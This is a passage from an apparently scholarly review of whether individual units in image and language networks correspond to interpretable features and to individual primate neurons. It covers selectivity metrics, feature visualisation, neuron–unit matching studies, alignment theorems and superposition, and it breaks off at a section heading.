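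Researchers have studied ten curve units in the fifth layer most closely. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven kinds of evidence about them. Inputs optimised to activate the units show curves, as do the natural pictures that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves also activate the units, by up to 24 standard deviations above a unit's average. When the researchers rotated a picture that activated one unit, that unit's activation gradually fell while the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. The incoming weights add up short pieces of curve along an arc, and the outgoing weights lead to units for circles and spirals. The team also set the weights of a replacement by hand, following the procedure it had read from the network, and the replacement behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes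 this reconstruction.

The case is strong because the methods have different weaknesses, but it mostly concerns strong activations, which are rare. The unit that *Curve Detectors* examines most closely is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the pictures that activated the unit strongly contained a suitable curve, but most pictures with curves seemed to activate it weakly or not at all. The team gave no hit rate because it thought labelling errors would dominate the figure.

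The team proposed weighting each activation by its size instead. If 100 pictures activate a unit at 1 and five activate it at 30, the five supply 150 of the total output of 250, or 60 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the curve unit's output. The team attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which it found by tracing the unit's input back through the weights. That may well be right, but the team was using one of its own methods to overrule the labels that should have served as a check on that method.

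Some orientations also have no dedicated curve unit among the ten. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations of many units as a few features from a large learned set. This recovered curve features that fill gaps in the family and that a search of single units had missed.

Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to dogs' heads from any angle and another that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They could find nothing that these three had in common, so the second unit is polysemantic.

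### A person's photograph, drawing and name

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image network and a text network trained together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the image network and compared some of its units to the human neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to paintings of Jesus, crosses and his written name. By contrast, a face unit in InceptionV1 barely responds to drawn faces or text.

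Goh and colleagues studied a Donald Trump unit in most detail, labelling about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the pictures that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The unit responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, so the team compares such units to topics rather than to a grandmother cell. The 90 per cent figure covers only the unit's strongest responses, and the unit could still fail to respond strongly to many pictures of Trump.

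The team also found interpretable units beyond those for a few celebrities. In a random sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, it judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent obscure. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent, and the team was judging evidence for its own claim. CLIP represents most of the individuals it recognises with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, adds that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but a search found no San Francisco unit.

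CLIP's response to written names can lead it to misclassify images. When Goh and colleagues covered a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod", the model classified it as an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence. Feucht finds the comparison with Halle Berry neurons a little odd, since CLIP is trained to match pictures to words. She was surprised only that single units carry some of the resulting concepts. She also notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who worked on the 2005 recordings, has since come to doubt that line of work. The CLIP result shows that training on captions can produce units with this pattern of responses, but it isn't evidence that neurons in the medial temporal lobe acquire theirs in the same way.

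### Units in language models

Optimising an input is harder for text than for images, because a token cannot be adjusted gradually as a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore rely more on collecting texts that activate a unit, or on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to k units. With k = 1, probing means finding the one unit whose activation best separates, for example, German text from other text.

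In Feucht and Bau's summary, some units in the middle layers respond to a broad property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Many units in the early layers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a range of unrelated short sequences of tokens. Gale and colleagues cite reports that older recurrent language models had units for grammatical number, which their discoverers called grandmother cells.

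If a probe's comparison texts contain no programming language other than Python, a unit that responds to any code will look like a Python unit. The probe's label can also be too coarse. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a small model might have one unit for capital letters, while a larger model has separate units for capitals in acronyms, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "capitals" could then score worse on the larger model, even though its units are more specific.

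### Do object detectors detect objects?

Gale and colleagues tested the claims about object units with a method from signal detection. A unit used to detect a class of object needs an activation threshold. The threshold determines the hit rate, which is the share of pictures of that object that activate the unit above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all other pictures that do.

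The pictures that activate a unit most strongly are not enough to determine its hit rate or its false-alarm rate. Suppose 300 of 100,000 pictures show buses, and the 100 pictures that activate a unit most strongly all show buses. If the threshold is just below the activation for the hundredth picture, the unit's precision, the share of pictures above the threshold that show a bus, is perfect. But the other 200 buses fall below the threshold, so the hit rate is only 33 per cent. Lowering the threshold until 270 buses exceed it raises the hit rate to 90 per cent. If 5 per cent of the other pictures now exceed it too, there are 4,985 false alarms, and only about one in 20 pictures above the threshold shows a bus.

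Researchers took 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, ran them through the network, and measured about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. One of the most selective units responds to Monarch butterflies, which appear in 1,241 of the photographs.

| Measure of the Monarch unit | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest pictures that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
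| Share of all Monarch pictures among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

The class selectivity index is the difference between a unit's mean activation for a class and its mean for everything else, divided by the sum of the two, like the index for face cells. It misleads when most pictures don't activate the unit. A unit that responded only to a single butterfly picture would score 1, the maximum. In AlexNet, the hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had only 11 pictures of the relevant class among the 100 that activated it most. The index also hardly distinguishes one class from another. In the last hidden layer, units averaged 0.85 for their best class and 0.83 for their second best.

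Only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures are among the 60 pictures that activated the unit most strongly, and 72 did not activate it at all, even though the unit is an excellent Monarch detector by the measures in the first two rows of the table. No unit in the network ranked more than 8 per cent of a class above every picture from other classes, whereas units in some small recurrent networks rank a whole class above everything else.

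The result in the last row of the table is less damning, and it depends on how rare Monarchs are among the pictures. The highest score on this measure, again for a Monarch unit, was 0.91. At the threshold that gives this score, the false-alarm rate is at most 9 per cent, which would be respectable in most experiments. But 9 per cent of the 720,000 other pictures is about 65,000, so as many as 98 per cent of the pictures above the threshold could show something else. (Gale and colleagues put the figure at over 99 per cent and call it a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of pictures above the threshold that are not Monarchs, and with a score of 0.91 it must be slightly lower.) The Aniston neuron was tested on only about 80 other pictures, so a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent would have produced about seven mistakes. If each such neuron responds to 50 or more different things, as Waydo and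 colleagues estimated, it would probably fail this test too.

To check network dissection, the team tested 49 units that earlier work had labelled bus detectors in two later networks, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and VGG-16. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly. The unit with the highest overlap score in one version of GoogLeNet had none, although buses activated it about three times as strongly as other pictures on average. These counts probably miss some buses, because each test picture has only one label, and a street scene labelled as something else may well contain a bus. Even so, the overlap score does not measure what most readers would take "bus detector" to mean.

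Gale and colleagues concede that the dispute is partly about words. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a detector should have some threshold at which it produces more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The units they examined don't meet that standard, but they do carry information about the classes. Many can fairly be described as responding more to one class, such as buses, than to most other things. The Monarch unit probably responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Other researchers found that removing the most selective units tends to harm recognition of the matching class most.

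### Optimised pictures that mislead

Feature visualisation is appealing because, unlike the other methods, it produces a picture in which everything is there to raise the unit's activation. Olah and colleagues treat this as evidence of a causal link. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether we can learn anything from this link about how the unit processes ordinary photographs.

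They began by building networks that deceive the method. Their first trick relies on a small classifier that separates photographs from the strange images that arise during optimisation, which it did with 99.49 per cent accuracy. Let E be 0 for a photograph and 1 for an optimised image, let F be the activation of the original unit and D that of a decoy, and let k be a very large number. The manipulated unit computes, in essence,

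A = max(0, F − kE) + max(0, D − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, the second term is zero and A equals F. During optimisation, the first term is zero and A equals D, so the procedure produces an image that strongly activates the decoy. The team made units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa, which lowered the network's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A second trick, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualisation and left accuracy unchanged.

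The tricks matter mainly to an auditor who receives a network from someone else, because nobody had tampered with the networks that researchers usually study. Geirhos and colleagues tested one such ordinary network, InceptionV1, by comparing how it processes photographs of a class with how it processes the optimised picture for that class. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, the activations for photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to those for optimised crocodiles than to those for photographs of pizza.

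This test shows that an input can drive a unit through a path in the network that photographs rarely activate. It covers only the output units, whose optimised pictures are the least like photographs, so it does not show that the pictures of curves for the fifth layer are wrong. The team also found that between 2.3 and 4.4 per cent of units in three versions of ResNet, a later image classifier, never became active for any picture in the training set. These figures count each copy of a unit separately, and under 1 per cent of whole channels were silent. The visualisations of silent channels were as rich as those of other channels, and nothing in them showed that the channels were silent. Geirhos and colleagues do not want to abandon the method. The practical lesson is to check each visualisation against natural inputs, as the work on curves did.

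### Asking people

How many units count as interpretable depends heavily on what people are asked. Bau and colleagues showed raters real image patches that strongly activated units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. By this standard, 76 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer were interpretable. For those units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels from network dissection and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the network dissection labels, because the method's collection of labelled images has few words for simple patterns.

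Gale and colleagues instead showed volunteers pictures optimised to activate units in an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of volunteers said "yes" for only 4.3 per cent of units in the same layer, compared with 59 per cent of output units. When volunteers agreed on an object for a hidden unit, it usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most. The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gale and colleagues told volunteers to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a unit that detected curves perfectly would have got a "no".

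In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that units were no easier for people to understand in larger models or in models trained on more pictures. Participants saw pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new pictures activates it more. They didn't have to name what the unit responds to, so units for textures and curves could do as well as units for dogs. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, covering 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, and some had units that were harder to predict. Bau and colleagues did count more distinct detectors in deeper networks, but they also got a higher count by tripling the number of units in one layer of AlexNet.

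## Do individual units match individual neurons?

Researchers compare a network with a brain directly by showing both the same pictures and relating their responses, usually by linear mapping. This method finds the weighted sum of all the unit activations in a layer that best reproduces one neuron's firing rate. Researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures and test the prediction on others, because a sum with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred responses exactly and still fail to predict new ones. One-to-one matching is a stricter method that pairs the neuron with a single unit and measures how similar their responses are.

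The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose two independent features, a and b, each vary across the pictures with a variance of 1. A brain has one neuron for a and another for b, while a network has the units

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Linear mapping works perfectly here, because (u + v)/√2 = a and (u − v)/√2 = b, but one-to-one matching does not. The covariance of u with a is 1/√2, and both have a variance of 1, so their correlation is about 0.71. No other pairing does better, so the best single unit accounts for only half of a neuron's variance. If 100 units each mixed 100 features evenly, the best correlation would be 0.1, but linear mapping could still be perfect.

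The network's axes are the brain's axes rotated by 45 degrees, apart from a change of sign. A linear mapping undoes any such rotation, so a high score means that the neuron's information is easy to extract from the layer, but not that any unit resembles the neuron. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) use biology to decide how flexible the mapping should be. They use the kind of mapping that relates one animal's responses to another's, and apply it in both directions, as they would between two brains.

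### Shape tuning in AlexNet and V4

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) presented AlexNet with the 362 shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had shown to macaques, and fitted its units with the same formula for curvature and position. Because a convolutional layer repeats each unit across the picture, they studied only the copies at the centre, which left 22,096 distinct units. Of these, 13 per cent responded to none of the shapes and 7 per cent to just one. They excluded units whose response sparseness fell outside the range found in V4 neurons.

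Many of the remaining units fitted the formula well. One in the second convolutional layer responded best to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and its responses correlated at 0.78 with the formula's predictions. A V4 neuron that preferred a sharp point on the left had a correlation of 0.76. From the second layer onwards, the median unit fitted somewhat better than the median of the 109 V4 neurons. But trial-to-trial noise lowers a neuron's correlation even if the formula describes the neuron perfectly. When Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this noise, the V4 median rose above the median of every layer.

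Training produced much of the resemblance. In a network with random weights, only 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the highest correlations in the trained network. The formula's flexibility does not explain the high correlations, because 99 per cent of correlations fell below 0.07 after the team shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes.

V4 neurons also keep their preferences when a shape moves. One neuron's responses to 56 shapes had a correlation of 0.97 with its responses to the same shapes shifted by a sixth of the receptive field. Units in the second layer were less consistent, and on average they still responded to shapes at positions where their preferences among those shapes had changed. But many units across the network were tuned to curvature and tolerated shifts almost as well as good V4 examples. The photographs that most activated some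 of these units, particularly in the middle layers, were consistent with a preference for object boundaries.

These results show that AlexNet and V4 share a kind of tuning, but the study did not pair units with neurons. A unit and a neuron could have the same preferred curvature and position and still differ in everything the formula misses. If the formula's predictions correlated at 0.78 with the responses of one and 0.76 with those of the other, and the unexplained parts of their responses were unrelated, the unit and neuron would correlate at only about 0.59 (0.78 × 0.76).

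### One unit for each electrode

Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, looked for pairs of units and neurons. They used electrode arrays in awake macaques to record from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in the inferotemporal cortex. The animals saw 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects from eight categories on unrelated backgrounds. In each of 14 image classifiers, the team searched the whole network for the unit whose activations correlated best with each site's spike counts between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

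In one of the best networks, NASNet-large, the median correlation between a neural site and the best single unit was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for the inferotemporal cortex. That unit therefore accounted for about 39 per cent of the variance (the correlation squared) at a typical V4 site and 19 per cent at a typical inferotemporal one. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have higher correlations in both areas. In every network, the layer that best matched V4 came before the layer that best matched the inferotemporal cortex, which is also their order in the brain.

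Searching a whole network for the best match inflates the correlation. Over 2,560 pictures, the correlation between two unrelated sets of responses varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the best of ten million unrelated units would reach about 0.10 by chance. Chance cannot explain a median of 0.62, but the search still favours larger networks, and the team scored each pair on the same pictures it had used to choose the pair. In a check with AlexNet, scores on withheld pictures levelled off as the team used more pictures to choose pairs, which suggests that the set was large enough for that network.

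These matches are also only loosely "one-to-one". Each electrode picked up one to three neurons, so Arend and colleagues refer to sites rather than cells. Several sites could match the same unit, and many often had their best match in the same channel, perhaps because the sites' responses were correlated.

Two further tests make the matches more convincing. In the first, the team trained a classifier to identify an object's category from the matched units, then gave it the recordings from the inferotemporal cortex. The classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. It applied the weights it had learned for each unit to the recording site matched to that unit, so it could succeed only if the two carried similar information about category.

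In a second test, of whether a layer's original axes matter, Arend and colleagues applied random rotations to the layer, replacing its channels with mixtures of the same channels, and repeated the search. A rotation removes no information, and the rotated layer would score as highly as the original under linear mapping. The best-unit correlations were generally lower after rotation, so the original units resemble neurons more than arbitrary mixtures do. Bau and colleagues had found a similar drop when they compared AlexNet's units with labelled concepts rather than with neurons.

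### Face neurons

The match was weaker in the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons have more complex preferences. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues found a closer match there by using a different kind of network, a β-VAE. Their data came from 159 neurons in one face patch of macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. A β-VAE is a type of autoencoder, a network that encodes each picture in a small set of latent units and then reconstructs the picture from their activations. Its loss also includes a penalty, weighted by the number β, that pushes the latent units to vary independently.

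The network, trained on the same faces, developed latent units for properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling. Human raters found these properties only moderately clear. When 300 raters chose a label for each of 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance.

To measure the match, Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of latent units, using a method that sets unnecessary weights to zero. They then calculated how evenly the weight was spread, with the entropy

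H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is a unit's share of the total weight. If two units have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.47, and if they have equal shares, it is 1. The lower the entropy, the higher the neuron's "alignment score", which reaches its maximum of 1 when a single unit has all the weight.

To set a ceiling for the β-VAE's score, the team took small groups of the recorded neurons, as many as the network had latent units, and scored each group against the whole recorded population as though it were a model. These groups scored below 1 because several neurons had similar preferences. The β-VAE scored about as high as the groups did, and higher than every alternative the team tried, including a network trained to recognise faces and a largely handcrafted model that had previously described such neurons best. The scores fell sharply when the team rotated the neural data, replacing the neurons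 with weighted mixtures of themselves, so the latent units matched the real neurons better than they matched the mixtures.

Among 400 β-VAEs, the ones that separated the properties of faces best also had the highest alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.96. The main results held for 62 faces that the networks had not seen in training. But the score depends on how concentrated the weights are, so a unit that has all the weight can have a high score and still account for little of the neuron's variance. Failing to find a difference from the ceiling also does not show that there is none. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, found that similar networks predict human brain scans well, but each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so their result cannot confirm the match for single cells.

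*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to compare units in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise faces, with neurons in a monkey and in people. The monkey recordings came from 53 channels in the inferotemporal cortex, each combining several neurons. The human recordings came from 667 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of eight surgical patients, and 76 of these neurons (11 per cent) responded differently to different people.

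The team measured how differently a population responded to the two celebrities in each pair, and tested whether pairs that were far apart in the network were also far apart in the brain. They were, for the middle and later layers in the monkey and for the later layers in people, where the agreement was strongest at the output. The human analysis relied mainly on the ten celebrities that the neurons represented most often, although all 50 gave a similar pattern. The result concerns populations rather than individual units, because a rotation leaves the straight-line distance between two patterns of activity unchanged. The systems with axes (a, b) and (u, v) would have identical distances, although no unit in one matches a neuron in the other beyond 0.71.

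Wang and colleagues also counted the units and neurons that responded selectively to one identity or to several. They found both kinds in the network and in people, consistent with the recordings of the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron. In the later layers, a larger share of units than of human neurons was selective for one person. Noise probably explains some of that gap, because it makes selectivity harder to detect in a neuron than in a unit with the same tuning. Even similar proportions would not show that particular units and neurons respond to the same faces.

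### Why the next layer makes axes matter

Several of these tests suggest that units and neurons have privileged axes, directions that line up with single elements and carry meaning that an arbitrary rotation would lose. A measure is sensitive to these axes if rotating one population lowers the score. The strictest such measure pairs each unit with exactly one partner. Soft matching lets a unit divide its match among several partners, so researchers can compare populations of different sizes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, credit Khosla and colleagues (2024) with extending the evidence for shared axes from edge-detecting units in early layers to a general result. Brains and networks can match in the tuning of individual elements, as well as in what a linear mapping recovers. Some of those elements are voxels, small blocks of tissue measured by a brain scanner, so the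 finding does not always concern single neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical reason for the agreement. They consider two networks, A and B, and look at each layer's totals, the weighted sums before the activation function. Let z_A and z_B be the lists of totals in corresponding layers. The layers are weakly aligned if, for every input,

z_B = T·z_A + c

where the weights T and constants c stay fixed and the mapping never sends two different lists to the same result. A mapping of this form, weighted sums plus constants, is called affine. The layers are strongly aligned if each total in one network is a rescaled copy of a single total in the other. Weak alignment is thus a perfect linear mapping, and strong alignment is a perfect one-to-one match.

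The argument applies to axes that the task uses. With the rectified linear function (ReLU), the task uses a unit's axis if the unit's total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and at least one of its outgoing weights is not zero. A unit whose total is always above zero behaves like an ordinary weighted sum, and one whose total is always below zero contributes nothing.

When a gradual change in the input takes the total z of a used unit in A through zero, the slope of the unit's activation, max(0, z), switches between 0 and 1. If the unit's outgoing weight is w, the slope of the next layer's total changes by w, producing the kink. Other units contribute the same slope just before and just after the kink (unless one of them switches at the same inputs), so they don't cancel it. An affine map rescales and recombines the next layer's totals, and can remove the kink only by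 discarding information, which the definition forbids.

If the next layers of A and B are also weakly aligned, B's next layer must therefore have a kink at the same inputs. B can produce a kink only where the total of one of its own units passes through zero. Because the first layers are weakly aligned, that total is an affine function of A's totals, and it is zero wherever z is zero. If the inputs are varied enough, the only affine functions with that property are multiples of z, so B's unit is a rescaled copy of A's.

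The rotated system from the beginning of the section fails this test. Let a and b now be the totals of two units in A, with u and v the corresponding totals in B. Hold b at 1 and let a rise from −0.5 to 0.5:

| a | max(0, a) | max(0, u) | max(0, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0 |

A's unit stays at zero until a = 0 and then rises. Over the same range, B's first unit rises in a straight line and its second stays at zero, so no weighted sum of the two plus a constant can reproduce the bend in A's unit. The rotation affects linear mapping after the activation function, but not before it.

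Not every unit has to be used, so the theorem gives a minimum. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of that architecture can solve the task to a given loss. If A solves the task and both pairs of adjacent layers are weakly aligned, then

share of A's axes with a match in B ≥ m/d

If a task needs m = 60 of a layer's d = 100 axes, at least 60 per cent of the axes must match. If it needed only five, only 5 per cent would be guaranteed to match. A task is hard in this sense if the layer must use most of its units to perform it.

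### Do real networks and brains meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi do not measure m for any network. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks because the loss of language models keeps falling as their size, data and computing power increase, which suggests that the additional units are useful. This evidence is indirect, since a layer can use a unit even when a narrower layer could have learned the task equally well.

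Wang and colleagues silenced 30 per cent of the units in one layer of their face network at a time. Except in the first layer, this had little effect on how well a classifier could distinguish identities using the activations of later layers. If a layer can lose 30 per cent of its units without much harm, the task requires at most about 70 per cent of them, so m/d is at most about 0.7 at that standard of performance. Retraining the network after silencing the units might lower this figure. The estimate is rough because it is based on the classifier's accuracy rather than the network's own loss, but similar experiments could supply the value of m/d, which the theorem does not give. Yamins and Nayebi suggest pruning units and retraining narrower networks for the same purpose.

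Agreement at adjacent layers is a safer assumption when both systems are artificial. Thobani and colleagues trained several networks similar to AlexNet from different random starting weights. At each layer, the units' totals before the activation function were close to linearly aligned across networks. Alignment was much worse after the activation function but recovered in the next layer's totals. Yamins and Nayebi call this pattern zippering and interpret the repeated loss of alignment as a sign that the nonlinearities are in use.

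Yamins and Nayebi also prove that alignment at the last layer spreads back to earlier layers, so two networks with equivalent outputs should agree throughout. This theorem requires minimal networks, in which no unit's function is redundant, and holds for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights. They leave open whether training, which does not sample the possible weights evenly, tends to produce these exceptions.

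Real alignment is never exact, so they give a version for small errors. If e is the error at the last layer, the share of axes in an earlier layer that match to an accuracy of θ is at least

1 − e²·L²/((1 − θ)²·d)

where L is the most by which the intervening layers can amplify the error on the way back. Take d = 100, θ = 0.9 and e = 0.5. With no amplification (L = 1), at least 75 per cent of the axes must match. If three layers each double the error, L is 8 and the formula gives −15, which guarantees nothing. Nobody can tell which case applies to a real network without estimating L, and Yamins and Nayebi leave that calculation to future work.

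The available data on pairs of networks partly fit the theory. Yamins and Nayebi report in their review that independently trained image networks match better than chance, even under one-to-one measures. Transformers are a partial exception. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found little sign of privileged axes in image transformers, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to where in the network Kapoor's team looked. The vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer doesn't pass through a unit-by-unit nonlinearity, so nothing fixes its axes. The hidden units of the feed-forward layers do pass through such a nonlinearity, and the theorem applies to them.

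Brains are much further from meeting the conditions. Electrodes record spikes, which a neuron produces after its threshold, and even two copies of the same artificial network disagree considerably when compared at the equivalent stage. Because areas of the cortex feed back to one another, it is unclear which population of neurons would count as the "next layer". The theorem also assumes that each element computes a weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinearity, which is a poor description of a pyramidal neuron with active dendrites. The redundancy that Higgins and colleagues found among face neurons is hard to reconcile with minimality, although Yamins and Nayebi speculate that saving energy would favour minimal brains.

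The most doubtful condition may be that the network and the brain perform the same task. A monkey's visual system evolved partly to guide movement and recognise companions, not to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. Solutions to different tasks may still resemble each other if both tasks depend on the same world. Yamins and Nayebi discuss this possibility, but their theorems do not cover it, and they expect the resemblance to be much weaker.

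Yamins and Nayebi's suggestion that the search for the right measure of similarity is "a bit moot" is premature. Soni and colleagues (2024), whose results they cite, scored many networks against brain data using linear mapping and two measures based on the similarity of responses to different stimuli. The correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the choice of measure still affects which network looks most like a brain. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the disagreement to either duplicated features or uneven sampling of neurons, and say that current data are not enough to determine which. Their theorem gives a good reason to expect shared axes between networks that solve the same demanding task, but it does not yet provide a quantitative prediction for any individual neuron.

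### Neurons predict units poorly

Linear mapping is normally used to predict neurons from network units. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) also tests the reverse, predicting each unit from a weighted sum of neurons. The paper traces this reverse test to Muzellec and Kar, who reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* earlier in 2026 that networks predict neurons much better than the reverse.

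Kostousov and colleagues used recordings from 168 sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, with 3,200 pictures and 50 presentations of each. The network was a ResNet-50 that had learned, without labels, to give similar outputs to different versions of the same photograph. They analysed one of its later layers. The recorded sites accounted for only 12 per cent of the variance of the average unit. The team combined the scores for the two directions, F for predicting neurons and R for predicting units, into

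2FR/(F + R)

which is low if either score is low. The combined score was about 20 per cent, which implies that F was roughly 60 per cent.

This gap could mean that the network represents many things that the monkey's brain does not, but a gap this large could also arise between two identical systems if researchers recorded only part of one. Suppose a brain and a network each have 1,000 elements, one for each of the same 1,000 independent features, and an experimenter records 168 of the neurons. Every recorded neuron perfectly matches a unit in the network, so F is 100 per cent. Only 168 of the 1,000 units match a recorded neuron, and the other 832 can't be predicted from the recordings, so R averages 16.8 per cent. Real features are correlated, which would raise R, but the example shows that a low R from a small sample isn't enough to establish a difference between the systems.

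Noise matters less, because the team kept only sites with a reliability above 0.7. In the reverse direction, the noisy responses are the predictors, and noise in a predictor weakens the prediction even if its true response matches the unit exactly. But if 70 per cent of a site's variance is repeatable, the site could still account for 70 per cent of the variance of a perfectly matching unit before any correction, so noise of that size cannot reduce a true match to 12 per cent.

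Kostousov and colleagues tested whether the gap depends on the network by retraining it and keeping the recordings the same. They added a loss term that controlled how the variance of the layer's activity was distributed over its main directions. When the variance was concentrated in fewer directions, R rose from 12 to 29 per cent and the combined score rose to 31. They describe the fall in F as modest, but if these averages describe the same networks, F dropped from around 60 per cent (imprecise because of rounding) to about 33, so much of the narrowing of the gap came from predicting neurons less well.

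The recordings were the same for every network, so their limits alone cannot explain why R differed between networks. But sparse recording could still have caused the original gap. A network whose activity varies in fewer directions is easier to predict from 168 sites, whether or not it has become more brain-like. The study also covered only one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings.

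A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of predictors. In the example with 1,000 features, a random sample of 168 units would predict an average of 16.8 per cent of the neurons' variance, and the asymmetry would disappear. Researchers could also add recording sites and measure how R changes. If R kept rising towards F, the small sample would explain the asymmetry. If R levelled off far below F, and below the level at which one monkey's neurons predict another's, the network would have dimensions that this part of the monkey brain lacks.

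## Is a single unit or neuron the right thing to compare?

Matching single units to single neurons is a sensible test only if single units and neurons represent individual features. A feature could instead correspond to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across many units, and a layer has far more directions than units. In that case, pairing a unit with a neuron would mean comparing one mixture of features with another.

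### Three features in two units

Two units can represent two features without any overlap. They can also hold a third, at a price, if the features are rarely active together. This is superposition, the representation of more features than there are units. Give each feature one weight on each unit, so that the three pairs of weights form arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

| Feature | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 |
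|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These units have no activation function, so their activations can be negative. We read a feature back by multiplying each activation by that feature's weight on the unit, adding the two products and applying the rectified linear function (ReLU). If only A is active, with a value of 1, the activations are 1 and 0. The sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the readout matches the input exactly. If A and B are both active with a value of 1, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active with a value of 1, they cancel and both activations are 0, the same as when no feature is active.

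The first unit responds to all three features, since A raises its activation and B and C lower it. Its activation is −0.5 when either B or C is present alone, so someone who recorded only this unit could not tell B from C.

Whether sharing reduces the error depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability p. The expected squared error of the shared layer is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving A and B a unit each and always guessing the average for C has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower error if p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the error is about 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without it.

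*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the small-network experiments that Elhage and colleagues used to introduce this account in 2022. One network had to compress 32 features, each absent from 95 per cent of inputs, into eight units. It dropped the ten features that counted least in the loss and represented the other 22 well. In control networks with as many units as features, every feature eventually got its own dimension. In the sparsest setting, about 82 per cent of features shared dimensions until Bal trained the networks for longer, so insufficient training can look like superposition.

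How much can be recovered from a crowded layer also depends on the readout method. A single unit can carry two features with opposite weights, so that its activation is f₁ − f₂. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The reading of 0.5 in the three-feature example also comes from the readout. A slower procedure that searches for the smallest non-negative values of A, B and C that reproduce the activations finds exactly 1, 1 and 0. Only the case in which all three features are active cannot be recovered.

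### Polysemantic units without superposition

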